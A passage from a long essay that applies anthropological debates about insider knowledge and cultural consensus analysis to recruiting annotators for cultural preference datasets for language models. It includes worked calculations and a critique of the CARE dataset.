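Trask also attacked Jocelyn Linnekin, an anthropologist at the same university, for suggesting that Hawaiian ideas about caring for the land came from current politics and were therefore inauthentic. Johnson (2008), in *Authenticity, Invention, Articulation*, considers this a misreading. He thinks Linnekin held that people construct their traditions but didn't conclude that this makes the traditions false, and that Keesing came much closer to saying so. Linnekin left the department after the dispute.

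Trask made a fuller case for what insiders know in an essay aimed at historians, the title essay of her book *From A Native Daughter*. At school she learned that Hawaiian chiefs were despots who owned all the land and kept the people as serfs. Her mother told her that nobody had owned the land. When Trask studied the historians, she found that none of them had learned Hawaiian.

One of Trask's arguments depends on Hawaiian grammar. The language marks possession in two ways, with an *a* form for things a person acquires, such as food, and an *o* form for things that are part of who a person is, such as a body or parents. Land takes the *o* form. Trask concluded that land was inherent to the people and that the chiefs could not have owned it. A historian who didn't know Hawaiian could not have thought of this argument or tested it. Someone who knows the language might still question the conclusion,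 since speakers also use the *o* form for houses, canoes and clothes.

The essay also describes a public discussion of the American-backed overthrow of the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893. A historian from the mainland told Trask that there was no real evidence of Hawaiian opposition to annexation, only scattered comments. She recited a Hawaiian song from 1893 that urges people not to sign the enemy's paper, and passed on her grandmother's account of weeks of wailing across the islands. He answered that neither was evidence. He was surely wrong about the song, which Hawaiians composed at the time about annexation. In the 1990s, the Hawaiian scholar Noenoe Silva drew public attention to petitions from 1897 in which more than 21,000 people opposed annexation.

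Inherited knowledge was a less reliable guide to the distant past. Trask wrote that historians had dated the settlement of Hawaii to about AD 1100, but that archaeologists had confirmed what Hawaiian genealogies implied, that people had settled the islands by about AD 400. Radiocarbon studies since 2010 have mostly favoured a date of around 1000 or later.

### What neither of them settled

In *Reply to Trask*, Keesing (1991) rejected Trask's division between insiders and outsiders. Plenty of insiders, he wrote, had Swiss bank accounts and were selling their village cousins' forests and fish to foreign companies. He added that Indigenous academics had become powerful and lived much like their white colleagues, and he suspected that they appealed to a shared racial or cultural essence to hide the distance between themselves and the rural poor. His description made Trask's position sound more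 comfortable than it was. A campus controversy in 1990–91 seriously threatened her job, according to Holmstrom's *A Hawaiian Activist's Fight*.

Keesing also admitted in his reply that the first version of his article had mentioned Hawai'i only in passing. He had expanded that part at the editor's request while doing fieldwork in Solomon Islands, using materials that others sent him and relying mainly on Linnekin's research. This weakened his position, because he had known the Kwaio for 25 years but was writing about Hawaiians largely from another outsider's work.

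Keesing's point about class is still a good one. A prominent member of a group may have different interests from its poorer members, and a recruiter who finds prominent members first should worry about that. But a difference in interests doesn't prove a difference in opinion. Keesing offered no evidence that poor Hawaiians disagreed with Trask about land or annexation, which would have required asking them.

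Keesing also emphasized where ideas came from, which often doesn't matter. Friedman compares the Pacific with Greece, where people had long called themselves Romans. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, they adopted western Europe's idea that they were heirs of the ancient Greeks. At a school celebration in Athens in 1813, the schoolmaster handed each pupil an olive branch and a new name, such as Pericles or Themistocles. Greeks today are just as attached to that ancestry, even though their forebears learned of it from foreigners. Friedman adds that if every account of a culture misrepresents it, as Keesing's theory seems to imply, then Keesing's account does too.

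A Hawaiian annotator may prefer an answer that describes land as a relative. That preference is her own even if the idea became important only after colonisation. If she reports that Hawaiians disapprove of treating land as a mere commodity, whether she is right depends on what Hawaiians think now. Keesing's evidence would count against her only if she claimed that Hawaiians had thought so before Captain Cook arrived in 1778. Most preference data concern the present, so an invented tradition does less harm in them than in a history book.

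Trask's reply leaves open which Hawaiians hold the power to define. Najita, in *History, Trauma, and the Discursive Construction of “Race”*, explains that Trask based Hawaiian identity on genealogy, meaning descent from the islands' first people. Genealogy can establish who is Hawaiian, but not which Hawaiians should speak for the rest. Even membership is less definite than a box on a form suggests. Johnson counts at least five ways academics and politicians use the category "Hawaiian", one of which requires a certain share of Hawaiian ancestry.

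Johnson gives several examples of Hawaiians disagreeing about their own traditions. In a dispute over ancient ritual objects from the Kawaihae caves, 14 Native Hawaiian organisations and a museum opposed one another. Hawaiians have also disagreed about the *Hōkūle'a*, an ocean-going canoe that began with an anthropologist's sketches and grant proposals and became a symbol of Hawaiian pride. In 2007 an activist suggested renaming it the U.S.S. *Hawai'i* because its captain had refused to let it join an anti-military protest in Japan. The builders of another canoe wanted wooden hulls to make it more authentic than the fibreglass *Hōkūle'a*, but they couldn't find suitable Hawaiian timber and used Alaskan fir.

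Johnson thinks outsiders can be useful in such disputes if they stay in close touch with all sides and describe how the competing claims together make up a living tradition, without declaring one authentic. A developer could follow this advice by recording each group's answer separately. The developer would then have better information, but still wouldn't know whose permission to seek.

### "Native" anthropologists and people between cultures

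An insider trained as an anthropologist would have both kinds of expertise, and Franz Boas, a founder of American anthropology, expected material recorded by such a person to be especially trustworthy. But Narayan (1993), in *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?*, doubts that these anthropologists have a single inside view to offer.

Kirin Narayan grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and a German-American mother, and colleagues called her a "native" anthropologist when she worked in India. In Nasik, her father's hometown, people knew her as Ramji Mistri's granddaughter. In the Himalayan foothills, village women sometimes introduced her as a local, because her mother lived nearby, and sometimes as a visitor from Bombay. At weddings, where a foreign guest added prestige, they announced that she had come all the way from America.

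M. N. Srinivas had similar experiences, so her mixed parentage doesn't fully explain hers. He was Indian by birth and upbringing, and went from Oxford to study the village of Rampura in Mysore, the state where his family had lived for generations. Srinivas was a Brahman, but he had grown up in a city and hadn't absorbed the rules that village Brahmans followed. The headman scolded him for shaving after his ritual bath instead of before it. Villagers were fond of him, but they agreed among themselves to keep quiet about incidents involving sex, money or vendettas. On a recruitment form, Srinivas would have matched Rampura on country, region, religion and even caste.

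Narayan would drop the division between native and other anthropologists and ask instead whether researchers treat the people they describe as material for a career or as people with their own views, who may criticise the research. This is a fair test of conduct, but readers can hardly apply it without seeing the relationship, and a warm relationship can mislead the researcher too. Clifford (2004) reports a warning from the Native American scholar Vine Deloria that individual friendships don't prove that unequal power has gone away.

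Lila Abu-Lughod had gone further two years before Narayan, in "Writing Against Culture" (1991). She used the word "halfies" for people whose national or cultural identity is mixed through migration, foreign education or parentage. Abu-Lughod, who has a Palestinian father and an American mother, did her fieldwork among Bedouin families in Egypt. She argued that halfies can't easily present the people they study as wholly other, because they partly belong to that group, and that they must answer to readers on both sides. Narayan thought the term was too neat because nobody's identity divides cleanly in two.

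Abu-Lughod mainly criticised the word "culture". Anthropologists had adopted it partly to replace "race", and unlike "race" it doesn't imply that differences are inborn. But she argued that it often has a similar effect, because it makes a group look uniform, unchanging and separate from the writer's own. A reader who learns that a people practises polygyny doesn't learn what a particular husband and his wives think of the arrangement, or how they argue about it. She recommended writing about particular people and events, so that readers would see that members of the group hesitate, quarrel and change their minds.

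This would protect readers from many false generalisations. One unhappy wife refutes the claim that all Bedouin women accept polygyny. But accounts of households, however many or well told, can't establish how common her view is unless the researcher chose the households fairly. A survey finding that 60% of women object would also contradict the picture of a uniform culture, and it would give developers a figure they could use. The two methods correct different mistakes, since the survey measures how opinion is divided and the household study shows what the question means to the people answering it.

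### Why insider status still counts

Insiders may still know more than visitors, even if they disagree with each other and belong to the culture in varying degrees. Narayan herself describes what she gained from belonging: a network of relatives, years of acquaintance, the language, and often an unspoken emotional understanding with the people she studied. The villagers of Rampura would probably have hidden more from an Englishman than they hid from Srinivas.

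Knowing the language is the insider advantage that is easiest to demonstrate, as Trask's use of songs and grammar shows, but outsiders can learn it too. Trask told Western historians to put down their books, learn Hawaiian, and listen to the people and their stories. That advice would be pointless if only someone born Hawaiian could understand what the people said. A developer could apply the same idea by testing how well annotators know the relevant language and asking how long they have lived in the community, instead of relying on ancestry.

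Accountability is harder for an outsider to acquire, because a visiting researcher who misdescribes a custom can go home, while an insider may have to go on living among her critics. NDN History Research's *Deconstructing Anthropologists' Privilege, Colonialism, Decolonialism* (2026) collects statements by Indigenous scholars about these obligations. The Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith, for example, describes sharing knowledge as a long-term commitment that includes explaining the theories behind it, and calls it arrogant to assume that people won't understand them. Crowdwork removes most of this pressure, because an anonymous annotator's neighbours don't know how she voted.

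That anonymity may make people franker. A person who must face her relatives has a reason to be accurate, but also a reason to leave out whatever would embarrass them. Social pressure is also weaker than a mandate, because relatives can make an insider regret what she said, but they never appointed her and can't stop others from treating her as their representative.

Anthropology's history gives another reason to defend insiders. According to NDN History Research's *Describe what is meant when anthropology is labeled "colonial"*, the discipline tended to shut out Native people, other colonised people and women, on the assumption that they were too irrational to be objective. It is reasonable for insiders to insist that belonging to a culture is valuable if the profession treats it as a defect.

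Lanita Jacobs-Huey, an African American anthropologist who has studied how Black women talk about hair, developed this point in "The Natives Are Gazing and Talking Back" (2002). The article reviews the experiences of scholars who call themselves native. She found that many of them didn't assume the label gave them automatic insight. They had to negotiate trust and translate between academic and everyday speech like anyone else. They used the label tactically, to claim a place in a discipline that had treated people like them as objects of study and to remind other anthropologists that those people could now answer back.

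Jacobs-Huey's account is compatible with much of Narayan's. The word "native" may describe a scholar poorly and still be a good way for her to demand a hearing. However, this is not evidence that a particular person knows a particular custom. A developer may have good reason to hire more Nigerian annotators because earlier projects excluded them, but would still need to find out what each of them knows.

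### If only insiders may know

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote "Insiders and Outsiders" (1972) when some scholars were arguing that only Black researchers could properly understand Black life. He distinguished a strong doctrine, in which insiders have a monopoly on certain knowledge, from a weaker one, in which they merely have better access to it, and he asked where the strong doctrine would lead.

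The strong doctrine, he argued, can't be limited to the group its supporters want it for. If only Black people can understand Black people, then by the same reasoning only women can understand women, and a Black man can't understand a Black woman. Everybody belongs to many groups, so the circle of people entitled to speak keeps shrinking. Ten yes-or-no traits give 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. A national sample of 3,000 would have about three people for each on average, and two more traits would reduce that to less than one. By then, each person could speak for hardly anyone but herself. Something similar happened with the language models that Orlikowski and colleagues trained, which used a rare combination of traits to recognise one individual.

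The doctrine also applies in both directions. If outsiders can't understand insiders, then members of a minority can't understand the majority, although they often have to study it closely to get by. The doctrine would therefore rule out some of the best pages of *From A Native Daughter*. Trask writes that when Western historians called Hawaiians lazy, they revealed a belief that work must be continuous and a burden. This is a persuasive interpretation of Western culture by an outsider. She could reply that ten years away and a doctorate had made her partly an insider there too, but that would concede that people can become insiders through study and experience, so those born into a culture would have no monopoly on understanding it.

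Merton accepted that insiders often find some things easier to learn, and thought outsiders can notice what members take for granted, so each needs the other. This weaker view leaves open how much any particular informant knows. Anthropologists later built a formal model, cultural consensus analysis, that estimates each informant's knowledge from how much the informants agree with one another. Merton was writing about knowledge, and the philosopher Linda Alcoff has since asked the separate question of when anyone may speak for other people.

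### Applying the dispute to AI

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply these arguments to 20 cultural benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models. They sort the benchmarks by whether each treats culture as knowledge, preference, dynamics or bias, the same four categories used in *The Culture Funnel*. Most of the prominent benchmarks treat it as knowledge or preference. Citing Abu-Lughod and others, the researchers object that surveys of shared values make groups look more coherent than they are.

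They identify six common faults, including "treating individual annotators as cultural representatives", relying on platforms whose users are mostly Western and urban, treating countries as cultures, and using oversimplified survey questions.

The review describes these faults better than it shows how common they are, because AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand and analysed them qualitatively. One of their examples, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models and doesn't test cultural understanding. They also make the assumption they criticise. They defend their selection by writing that many of the datasets had expert or native annotators, "guaranteeing high-quality, culturally nuanced data", which is much the same as what Boas hoped for from trained natives.

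These criticisms were written with tests in mind, and they don't all carry over to preference data. A few well-informed people can establish what guests in a culture usually bring to a wedding, but not how many of its members would rather give something else. Treating a few annotators as a culture is therefore sometimes forgivable in a test of fact, but more serious with preference data. The criticism applies to how developers use the records, since a single rating in PRISM or Community Alignment represents only the person who gave it. A developer would make this mistake by training a "Chilean" reward model on ratings from PRISM's few dozen Chileans and treating its scores as Chile's.

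Treating countries as cultures does more damage to tests of fact than to surveys of preference. India has many wedding customs, so an answer key that lists one "Indian" custom will mark correct answers wrong. The percentage of Indian adults who prefer answer A is still meaningful, because the adults of India are a definite population even though they have no single culture. But a developer would be wrong to call the result Indian culture or assume it suits every community in India.

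AlKhamissi and colleagues also complain that many benchmarks reduce culture to facts a model can recall, such as foods and holidays. This complaint applies only to tests of fact, since choosing a preferred answer from two doesn't require recall. Their objection to crude survey formats applies to both tests of fact and preference tasks. A multiple-choice test may omit the right custom, just as someone who would give cash as a gift may have to choose between a vase and a lamp in a preference task.

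They want benchmarks to record dispute and ambiguity, and to accept more than one correct answer. For a test of fact, this means changing the answer key. Preference data often already contain the disagreement, so developers would instead need to change how they combine people's choices.

AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend involving cultural communities in designing and checking benchmarks. Preference projects could likewise let members of X help write the questions and candidate answers, so that cash might be among the answers shown. The developer would still have to decide which members to invite. Keesing's work suggests looking beyond the community's best-known academics and officials, while Trask would presumably have objected to the developer making the choice at all.

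## How many informants are enough: the cultural consensus model

If insiders know their culture to different degrees, as Merton thought, a visiting researcher needs to work out which informants know it well. She can't grade their answers without knowing the right ones, and the informants are her only source. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a mathematical model that estimates both the right answers and each informant's knowledge from how often the informants agree. The paper was published three years after Derek Freeman's book attacking Margaret Mead's account of Samoa renewed doubts about how anthropologists know what they report.

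The idea is that people who know an answer will give the same one, while people who guess will give different answers. Romney and colleagues cite James Boster, who led Aguaruna people in Peru through their gardens and asked what kind of manioc each plant was. The people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again later. By this measure, women knew more about manioc than men.

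### Grading a test without an answer key

The model makes three assumptions. First, the same set of correct answers applies to everybody, where "correct" means what the culture holds to be true. Second, informants answer independently, so they agree beyond chance only because each knows some of those answers. Third, all the questions are equally hard, so an informant has the same chance of knowing each answer. That chance is her competence, D, which runs from 0 to 1. When she doesn't know an answer, she guesses, and is equally likely to pick any of the L options.

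Two informants with competences Di and Dj both know the answer with probability DiDj, and then they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer one time in L. The probability of a match is therefore

DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L

For true-or-false questions, L is 2, and rearranging gives DiDj = 2 × (match rate) − 1. Suppose three informants answer a long list of such questions about weddings.

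| Pair | Match rate | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Ana and Cleo | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the two products that include Ana's competence and dividing by the third cancels Ben's and Cleo's competences and leaves the square of Ana's: 0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30 = 0.64. Ana's competence is therefore 0.8, which makes Ben's 0.5 and Cleo's 0.6, all calculated without yet knowing which answers were right.

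The competences then determine how much each person's answer counts. Ana knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly, so she is right 90% of the time and wrong 10%. If she says "true", the odds in favour of "true" increase by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. In general the multiplier is (1 + D)/(1 − D), which is 3 for Ben and 4 for Cleo. (Romney and colleagues add the logarithms of these numbers, which is equivalent.) If all three say "true", the odds are 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If Ana says "true" and the others say "false", the odds are 12 to 9 in favour of "false", a probability of only 57%. Had Ana's competence been 0.9, her multiplier would have been 19 and her answer would have outweighed the other two.

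Romney and colleagues tested this method on 41 students in California, using 40 true-or-false trivia questions whose answers were known. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' real scores, and the weighted answers were right on 39 of the 40 questions. The method got one statement wrong, that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus, because most of the students believed it and agreement can't expose a mistake that most informants share. With four of the students, two strong and two weak, the method still got 37 questions right.

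### From three thousand people to nine

The model also gives the number of informants a researcher needs, which depends on their average competence, how sure she wants to be of each answer, and what share of the questions she wants to settle at that level. These are some of the minimums that Romney and colleagues calculated for true-or-false questions.

| Average competence | Settle 95% of questions with 99% confidence | Settle 95% with 99.9% confidence | Settle 99% with 99.9% confidence |
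|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 29 | Well over 30 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 17 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

These numbers are much smaller than the 3,000 people per country in Meta's survey because each informant here is reporting on the same fact, though slightly unreliably. When a few informants agree, a different answer becomes implausible.

Romney and colleagues present the numbers as a rough guide. The table stops at 0.5 because they think the model probably doesn't apply if the average correlation between informants' answers is much below 0.3. The insiders who judged reclaimed slurs rarely reached 0.3.

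### Contagious diseases and cold medicines

Romney and colleagues tested the model on field interviews that Susan Weller had carried out in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people. She asked 24 residents which of 27 diseases were contagious, and 23 residents whether each one needed a "hot" or a "cold" medicine. Many scholars had treated the hot–cold distinction as a standard belief in Latin America.

To check whether informants share one set of answers, the researchers used factor analysis. It estimates a competence score for each informant so that the product of any two informants' scores is as close as possible to their observed agreement. These scores are the first factor. The analysis then measures how much of the remaining pattern a second set of scores, the second factor, could explain. If there is one culture, the first factor should be several times as large as the second (analysts now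 usually require at least three times), and nobody should have a clearly negative competence.

On contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. On hot and cold medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 residents had negative scores. Romney and colleagues then analysed the other 12 separately, in case they formed a culture of their own, and again found two factors of about equal size. They concluded that the residents had no coherent shared belief about which diseases needed which medicine. A researcher who had relied on one articulate healer might have published that healer's list as the Guatemalan system.

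A "culturally correct" answer can be medically wrong. Seventeen of the 24 residents said polio was not contagious, so that is the model's answer. Polio is contagious, but the answer may still be right as a report of what people in the town believed.

The model's confidence in these answers is harder to accept. Romney and colleagues report that it settled the answer for every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, yet residents split 14 to 10 on whether tonsillitis was contagious. Someone with a competence of 0.82 is right 91% of the time. If all 24 residents were that reliable, ten or more of them would be wrong on about one question in 50,000. Far more likely, tonsillitis was a harder question than measles, on which everyone agreed, or residents held two different opinions about it, and the confidence calculation allows for neither possibility. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found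 that the method as a whole tolerated questions of unequal difficulty, but they advise against relying heavily on the answer to any single question. Anyone using the model to write an answer key should check the raw split on each item as well as the computed confidence.

### When there are two answer keys

Suppose that X, the invented community from the wedding example, has a coastal and an inland branch with different customs. Ten informants answer true-or-false questions about weddings, and each has a competence of 0.8 in the customs of their own branch. Two people from the same branch give the same answer 82% of the time.

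If the branches hold opposite views on every question, a coastal and an inland informant match only 18% of the time, so the product of their competences is 2 × 0.18 − 1, or −0.64. Because the product is negative, one of the two competences must be negative, and the analysis gives one branch competences of 0.8 and the other −0.8. If the branches disagree on only half of the questions, informants from different branches match 50% of the time, as they would by guessing, and each branch forms its own factor. The size of a factor is the sum of its squared competences.

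| Informants | Branches disagree on | First and second factor | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 coastal, 5 inland | Every question | 6.4 and 0 | Fails, with five negative competences |
| 5 coastal, 5 inland | Half the questions | 3.2 and 3.2 | Fails, with two equal factors |
| 8 coastal, 2 inland | Half the questions | 5.1 and 1.3 | Passes, at about 4 to 1 |

The last row should worry a developer most, because the analysis gives the two inland informants a competence of 0 and their answers no weight, even though they know their own customs as well as anyone. On these assumptions, any branch that supplies less than a quarter of the informants will look like a few ignorant people. An analyst could still find such a branch by comparing pairs of informants as well as checking competence scores, since its members agree with each other 82% of the time. It would be safer to recruit enough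 people from each suspected branch and run the test on each branch separately. Gürkan and Suchow (2023) describe versions of the theory that can detect several incompatible sets of answers within one group.

A similar split appears in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether chatbots' answers suit Arab users. Three annotators, drawn from a pool covering five Arab regions, rated each of 9,738 items for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. Their ratings were usually within a point of each other, but each of the 50 most disputed items received both a 1 and a 5. For almost all of these 50, the annotators who gave the opposing ratings both gave coherent reasons. They most often disagreed about whether an appropriate answer should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or give an even-handed account.

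### Agreement for the wrong reason

The factor test protects less well against informants who aren't independent, because copying raises agreement just as knowledge does. Keesing, for example, worried about Polynesians who had learned about mana from scholars' books. A dozen readers of the same book would look highly competent on the test. *CARE* (2025), a preference dataset judged largely by international students, reports high correlations among its annotators, but these would be evidence of knowledge only if the students hadn't learned the same answers from living abroad.

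*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) is an extreme example. The study had a language model play four people from each of 20 countries, gave them 310 moral dilemmas, and ran the single-culture test on each country's panel of four. All 20 panels passed. The typical ratio of the first factor to the second was over 22, compared with about 5 among the Californian students and 9 for contagion in Guatemala. The study concludes that each panel shares one coherent consensus. That is true in a sense, because one model gave all the answers, but it is not evidence that people in that country share the consensus. Four human annotators trained together on the same guidelines could show the same effect more mildly.

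With only three informants, there is no way to test whether the model fits. Three informants form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown competences, and almost any three positive products have an exact solution. Ana, Ben and Cleo could therefore follow different traditions and still get respectable scores. Four informants form six pairs, which gives six equations for four unknowns, so the equations can at least be inconsistent. But AI datasets often have only three annotators per item.

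### Aunger's objection

Robert Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, argued that the model fails even at describing shared beliefs. He had interviewed 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about which foods they avoided. When he reran the analysis on different selections of people and questions, for instance leaving out the youngest informants, the "correct" answers changed significantly. Random samples from a single ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different ethnic groups. Individuals' competence scores also depended on whom he grouped them with. The highest scorers were not the people with the most schooling, the recognised keepers of tradition or those at the centre of social networks.

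Aunger also argued that agreement doesn't show that a belief is cultural, by which he meant learned from others. When Boster and Weller asked Americans to classify foods as "hot" or "cold", the Americans agreed with each other as much as people in a society with an explicit system of hot and cold foods. The Americans had no such system and had apparently improvised, using how spicy a food is and how warm people serve it. In Latin America, people do pass on hot–cold beliefs, but they disagree about them. Finally, Aunger objected that focusing on consensus can hide who produced it. Elites may have shaped the majority's answer, and the model treats dissenters merely as less competent.

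Romney replied in the same journal issue with *Culture Consensus as a Statistical Model*. The title suggests the defence that a statistical model has assumptions, and an analyst can check whether the data meet them. The original paper had already made this point and reported a domain where the data didn't meet the assumptions. Romney and colleagues had also cited evidence that high scorers can be real experts, such as a study in Mexico in which older women and healers agreed more about diseases than younger women and non-healers did.

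This defence deals with part of the criticism. Small samples always vary, especially where competence is low, and Aunger gives no figures for how many answers changed. He also concedes that some of his methods, including how he constructed samples and recoded answers, broke the unwritten rules of consensus analysis. His point about the Americans matters less to a developer than to an anthropologist, because a chatbot that gives the expected answer is useful regardless of where the expectation came from.

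But his central complaint stands, because the model cannot determine whose agreement should count. Ten graduates from the capital may pass every test and still give an accurate account only of what graduates in the capital think is proper. Collins (2019) notes in *Not Another Consensus Analysis* that researchers studying cultural meanings in the United States have routinely surveyed white, middle-class people, partly for convenience and partly because they assumed that these people report American norms correctly. If that assumption was false, the researchers would not have learned so from the model's calculations.

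### Why a few people can't report everyone's tastes

The model can justify relying on a few informants to report a norm because all their answers are evidence about the same fact. If nine informants report whether guests in X usually give cash and one is wrong, the other eight answers outweigh hers. But whether each informant personally likes giving cash is a separate fact about her, so one who dislikes it isn't mistaken, and she may represent a third of X. Even if a developer had drawn the nine at random, the margin of error on the share who like cash would be about 33 percentage points. Weighting the informants by how much they agree with the others would make the estimate worse, since it would discount people with unusual tastes.

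Romney and colleagues themselves limit the model to questions about a shared belief system, and say that "preference" data, in which each person may have their own view, need other kinds of models. The factor test won't always exclude such data, however. If most people in a group like the same things, their preferences can pass the test as a single culture, and the model will then give the majority's taste but not the proportion of people who share it.

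Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, apply the model to World Values Survey data from ten countries, on topics that include happiness and religious values. They compare people's answers with those of ten language models, some of which score as more "competent" than the people on certain topics. They caution that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority and shouldn't be taken as better cultural knowledge. This is especially clear for happiness, since a Greek who says she is unhappy is describing her own life, not Greek culture. Their scoring formula also drops minus signs, so a respondent who consistently opposed the majority could receive a high competence score.

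Their comparison is more useful for measuring lost disagreement. In five countries with little ethnic diversity, the language models' consensus matched the people's on 88% of questions about corruption, but the first factor explained 12 percentage points more of the variance among the models than among the people. A developer who replaced annotators with these models would often get the majority's answer right but would underestimate how many people reject it.

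The wording of the instructions can determine whether a task calls for knowledge or taste, as Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) show in *DialectLLM*. They wanted rules for turning American English into eight other national varieties, from Irish to Nigerian. Where they could, they hired expert linguists who were native speakers. Otherwise they hired three annotators from different backgrounds, who for Nigerian English were Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. The instructions asked about the country's usage instead of the annotator's own habits. Annotators rated each word, spelling or grammatical feature from 1 (never correct "in this locale") to 4 (required there), so someone who would never say "youse" could still rate it as common.

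This question calls for a report of a norm, so a few knowledgeable people can answer it. If three annotators, each with a competence of 0.8, agree on whether a feature is in use, the odds that they are right are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If one dissents, the odds that the majority is right fall to 9 to 1. In Nigeria, though, a dissenting Hausa annotator might be correctly describing northern usage, and three people are too few for the factor test to distinguish this from a mistake.

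For grammar, annotators also recorded in a second column whether it would be better for an AI system to use each feature. Every annotator rated the filler word "like" as common in speech but said a model should not use it. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of the features in a standard database of English grammar. This question has no answer key in Nigerian usage, because it is about how Nigerians want a machine to talk to them, and some may enjoy a chatbot that sounds like a friend.

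The researchers checked these judgments with three other native speakers for each of six dialects. On average, those speakers preferred replies limited to the approved features in 81% of comparisons, and replies with the full range of dialect features in 4%. In India, only 53% of comparisons favoured the restricted version. The results support the annotators' advice, but 18 people are too few to establish how many speakers would choose differently. If a tenth of Nigerians wanted a chatbot to talk the way they do, a randomly chosen panel of three would include none of them 73% of the time.

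## Students abroad as judges of their home culture: the CARE preference dataset

Raters can report how people in their culture talk only if they know. Research teams often recruit raters on their own campuses, where many of the candidates have left the country they are supposed to describe. *CARE*, a dataset built by researchers at Georgia Tech and Sony, took this approach for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. It contains 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers gave most of the ratings. The Chinese and Arab raters were international students. The Japanese raters appear to have been workers with degrees who had lived abroad, so some may have been back in Japan when they did the rating.

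### Questions from culture shock

The researchers first searched existing collections, chiefly Aya, a large multilingual set of questions and answers written by volunteers. Most of it had nothing to do with culture, such as a question about how many hearts an octopus has. They kept 457 of 14,210 Arabic items. The cultural questions they found were mostly about famous people, places, dishes and books. The existing sources together supplied only 175 questions about social norms and everyday habits in the three home cultures.

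To fill this gap, the students searched Reddit, Twitter and the Chinese sites Zhihu and RedNote for phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad". They used the posts as inspiration for about 650 new questions, of which 454 were about norms or everyday habits. Such questions in the dataset include whether people in China need to bring their own toilet paper to public places, and whether the time on a cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do.

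Someone who has never left China has little reason to ask either question. The researchers found some evidence for this when they searched Google for answers. Searches in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese generally found better pages about literature and cultural figures, but English searches found better ones about norms and everyday habits. The researchers suggest that locals leave these norms and habits unstated, while foreigners ask about them and write them down.

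Culture shock, however, makes students notice customs that differ from those of the country where they now live. The toilet paper question would occur to a student in Atlanta because American toilets supply paper, but a Chinese student in Tokyo or Lagos would notice other things. Customs that vary among Chinese people may never come up. Only 101 of the 3,490 questions concern part of a country, such as a city or province, and just seven of those are in Arabic.

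The total also overstates how much the dataset covers the three cultures, because only 2,245 questions are about them. The other 1,245 are written in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese but are about places such as Germany and the United States.

### Marking answers against a model answer

Nine language models answered each question. The raters ranked the answers from most to least culturally appropriate and scored each answer from 1 to 10. Two raters judged about 15,000 answers in Chinese.

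Raters were told to rely on a reference answer, which came from an existing source or from the annotators themselves. They were to score an answer below 6 if it contained wrong information, and to score correct answers higher the more useful detail they had. The ratings are therefore mostly reports of facts and norms rather than personal tastes, although the researchers call them preferences. For example, the reference answer to whether Chinese people like stinky tofu is that some do and many don't. Raters should give that answer high marks whether or not they like stinky tofu themselves.

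This works less well when the reference answer takes a position on something people dispute. One question is what Chinese speakers mean by *laowai*, an informal word for a foreigner. The researchers treat the word as neutral and count it as an error when a model calls it disrespectful. Chinese speakers are the best source on what they mean by the word, but some foreigners in China find it rude, and a panel of Chinese students can't report how it feels to be called a *laowai*.

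### What tuning changed

For each question, the researchers paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one. They used these pairs to tune four small models with direct preference optimization, then tested each model on 150 questions per culture that were left out of training. GPT-4o, which had also written some of the rated answers, scored each new answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference answer. The table shows average scores before and after tuning.

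| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 6.5 → 6.9 | 5.3 → 5.8 | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.8 → 4.9 | 3.3 → 3.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.3 → 7.6 | 4.6 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| Mistral | 3.5 → 3.6 | 2.1 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 2.3 |

The average gain was about 0.4 points. Mistral hardly improved, and its score on Chinese people, places and things fell from 3.0 to 2.4. The researchers conclude that preference tuning can't make up for a model's lack of basic knowledge.

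They also compared *CARE* with much larger sets of general preference data. For Chinese culture, *CARE* was clearly better. It raised Llama's score to 4.9, while general data raised it to at most 4.2 and left Gemma slightly worse than before. For Arab culture, the results were nearly equal. The best general set brought Gemma to 5.77 and Llama to 3.88, while *CARE* brought them to 5.85 and 3.87.

These results support training on questions about culture, but they provide little evidence about whether students abroad were the right people to judge the answers, because the general data differed in its questions as well as its judges. A fairer test would keep the questions and answers and change only the raters. The researchers came closest to this with MAPO, a method that ranks a model's own answers automatically with the help of a translation model. MAPO did better than the human ratings in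 three of the 12 combinations of model and culture.

GPT-4o's two roles also make the scores harder to interpret. It gave itself the highest scores of the nine models in all three languages, so many of the top-rated answers were probably its own. Tuning may have trained the small models to write in a way that GPT-4o scores highly. The researchers found a correlation of 0.93 between its scores and those of native speakers, which reduces this concern.

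### Why the raters agreed so well

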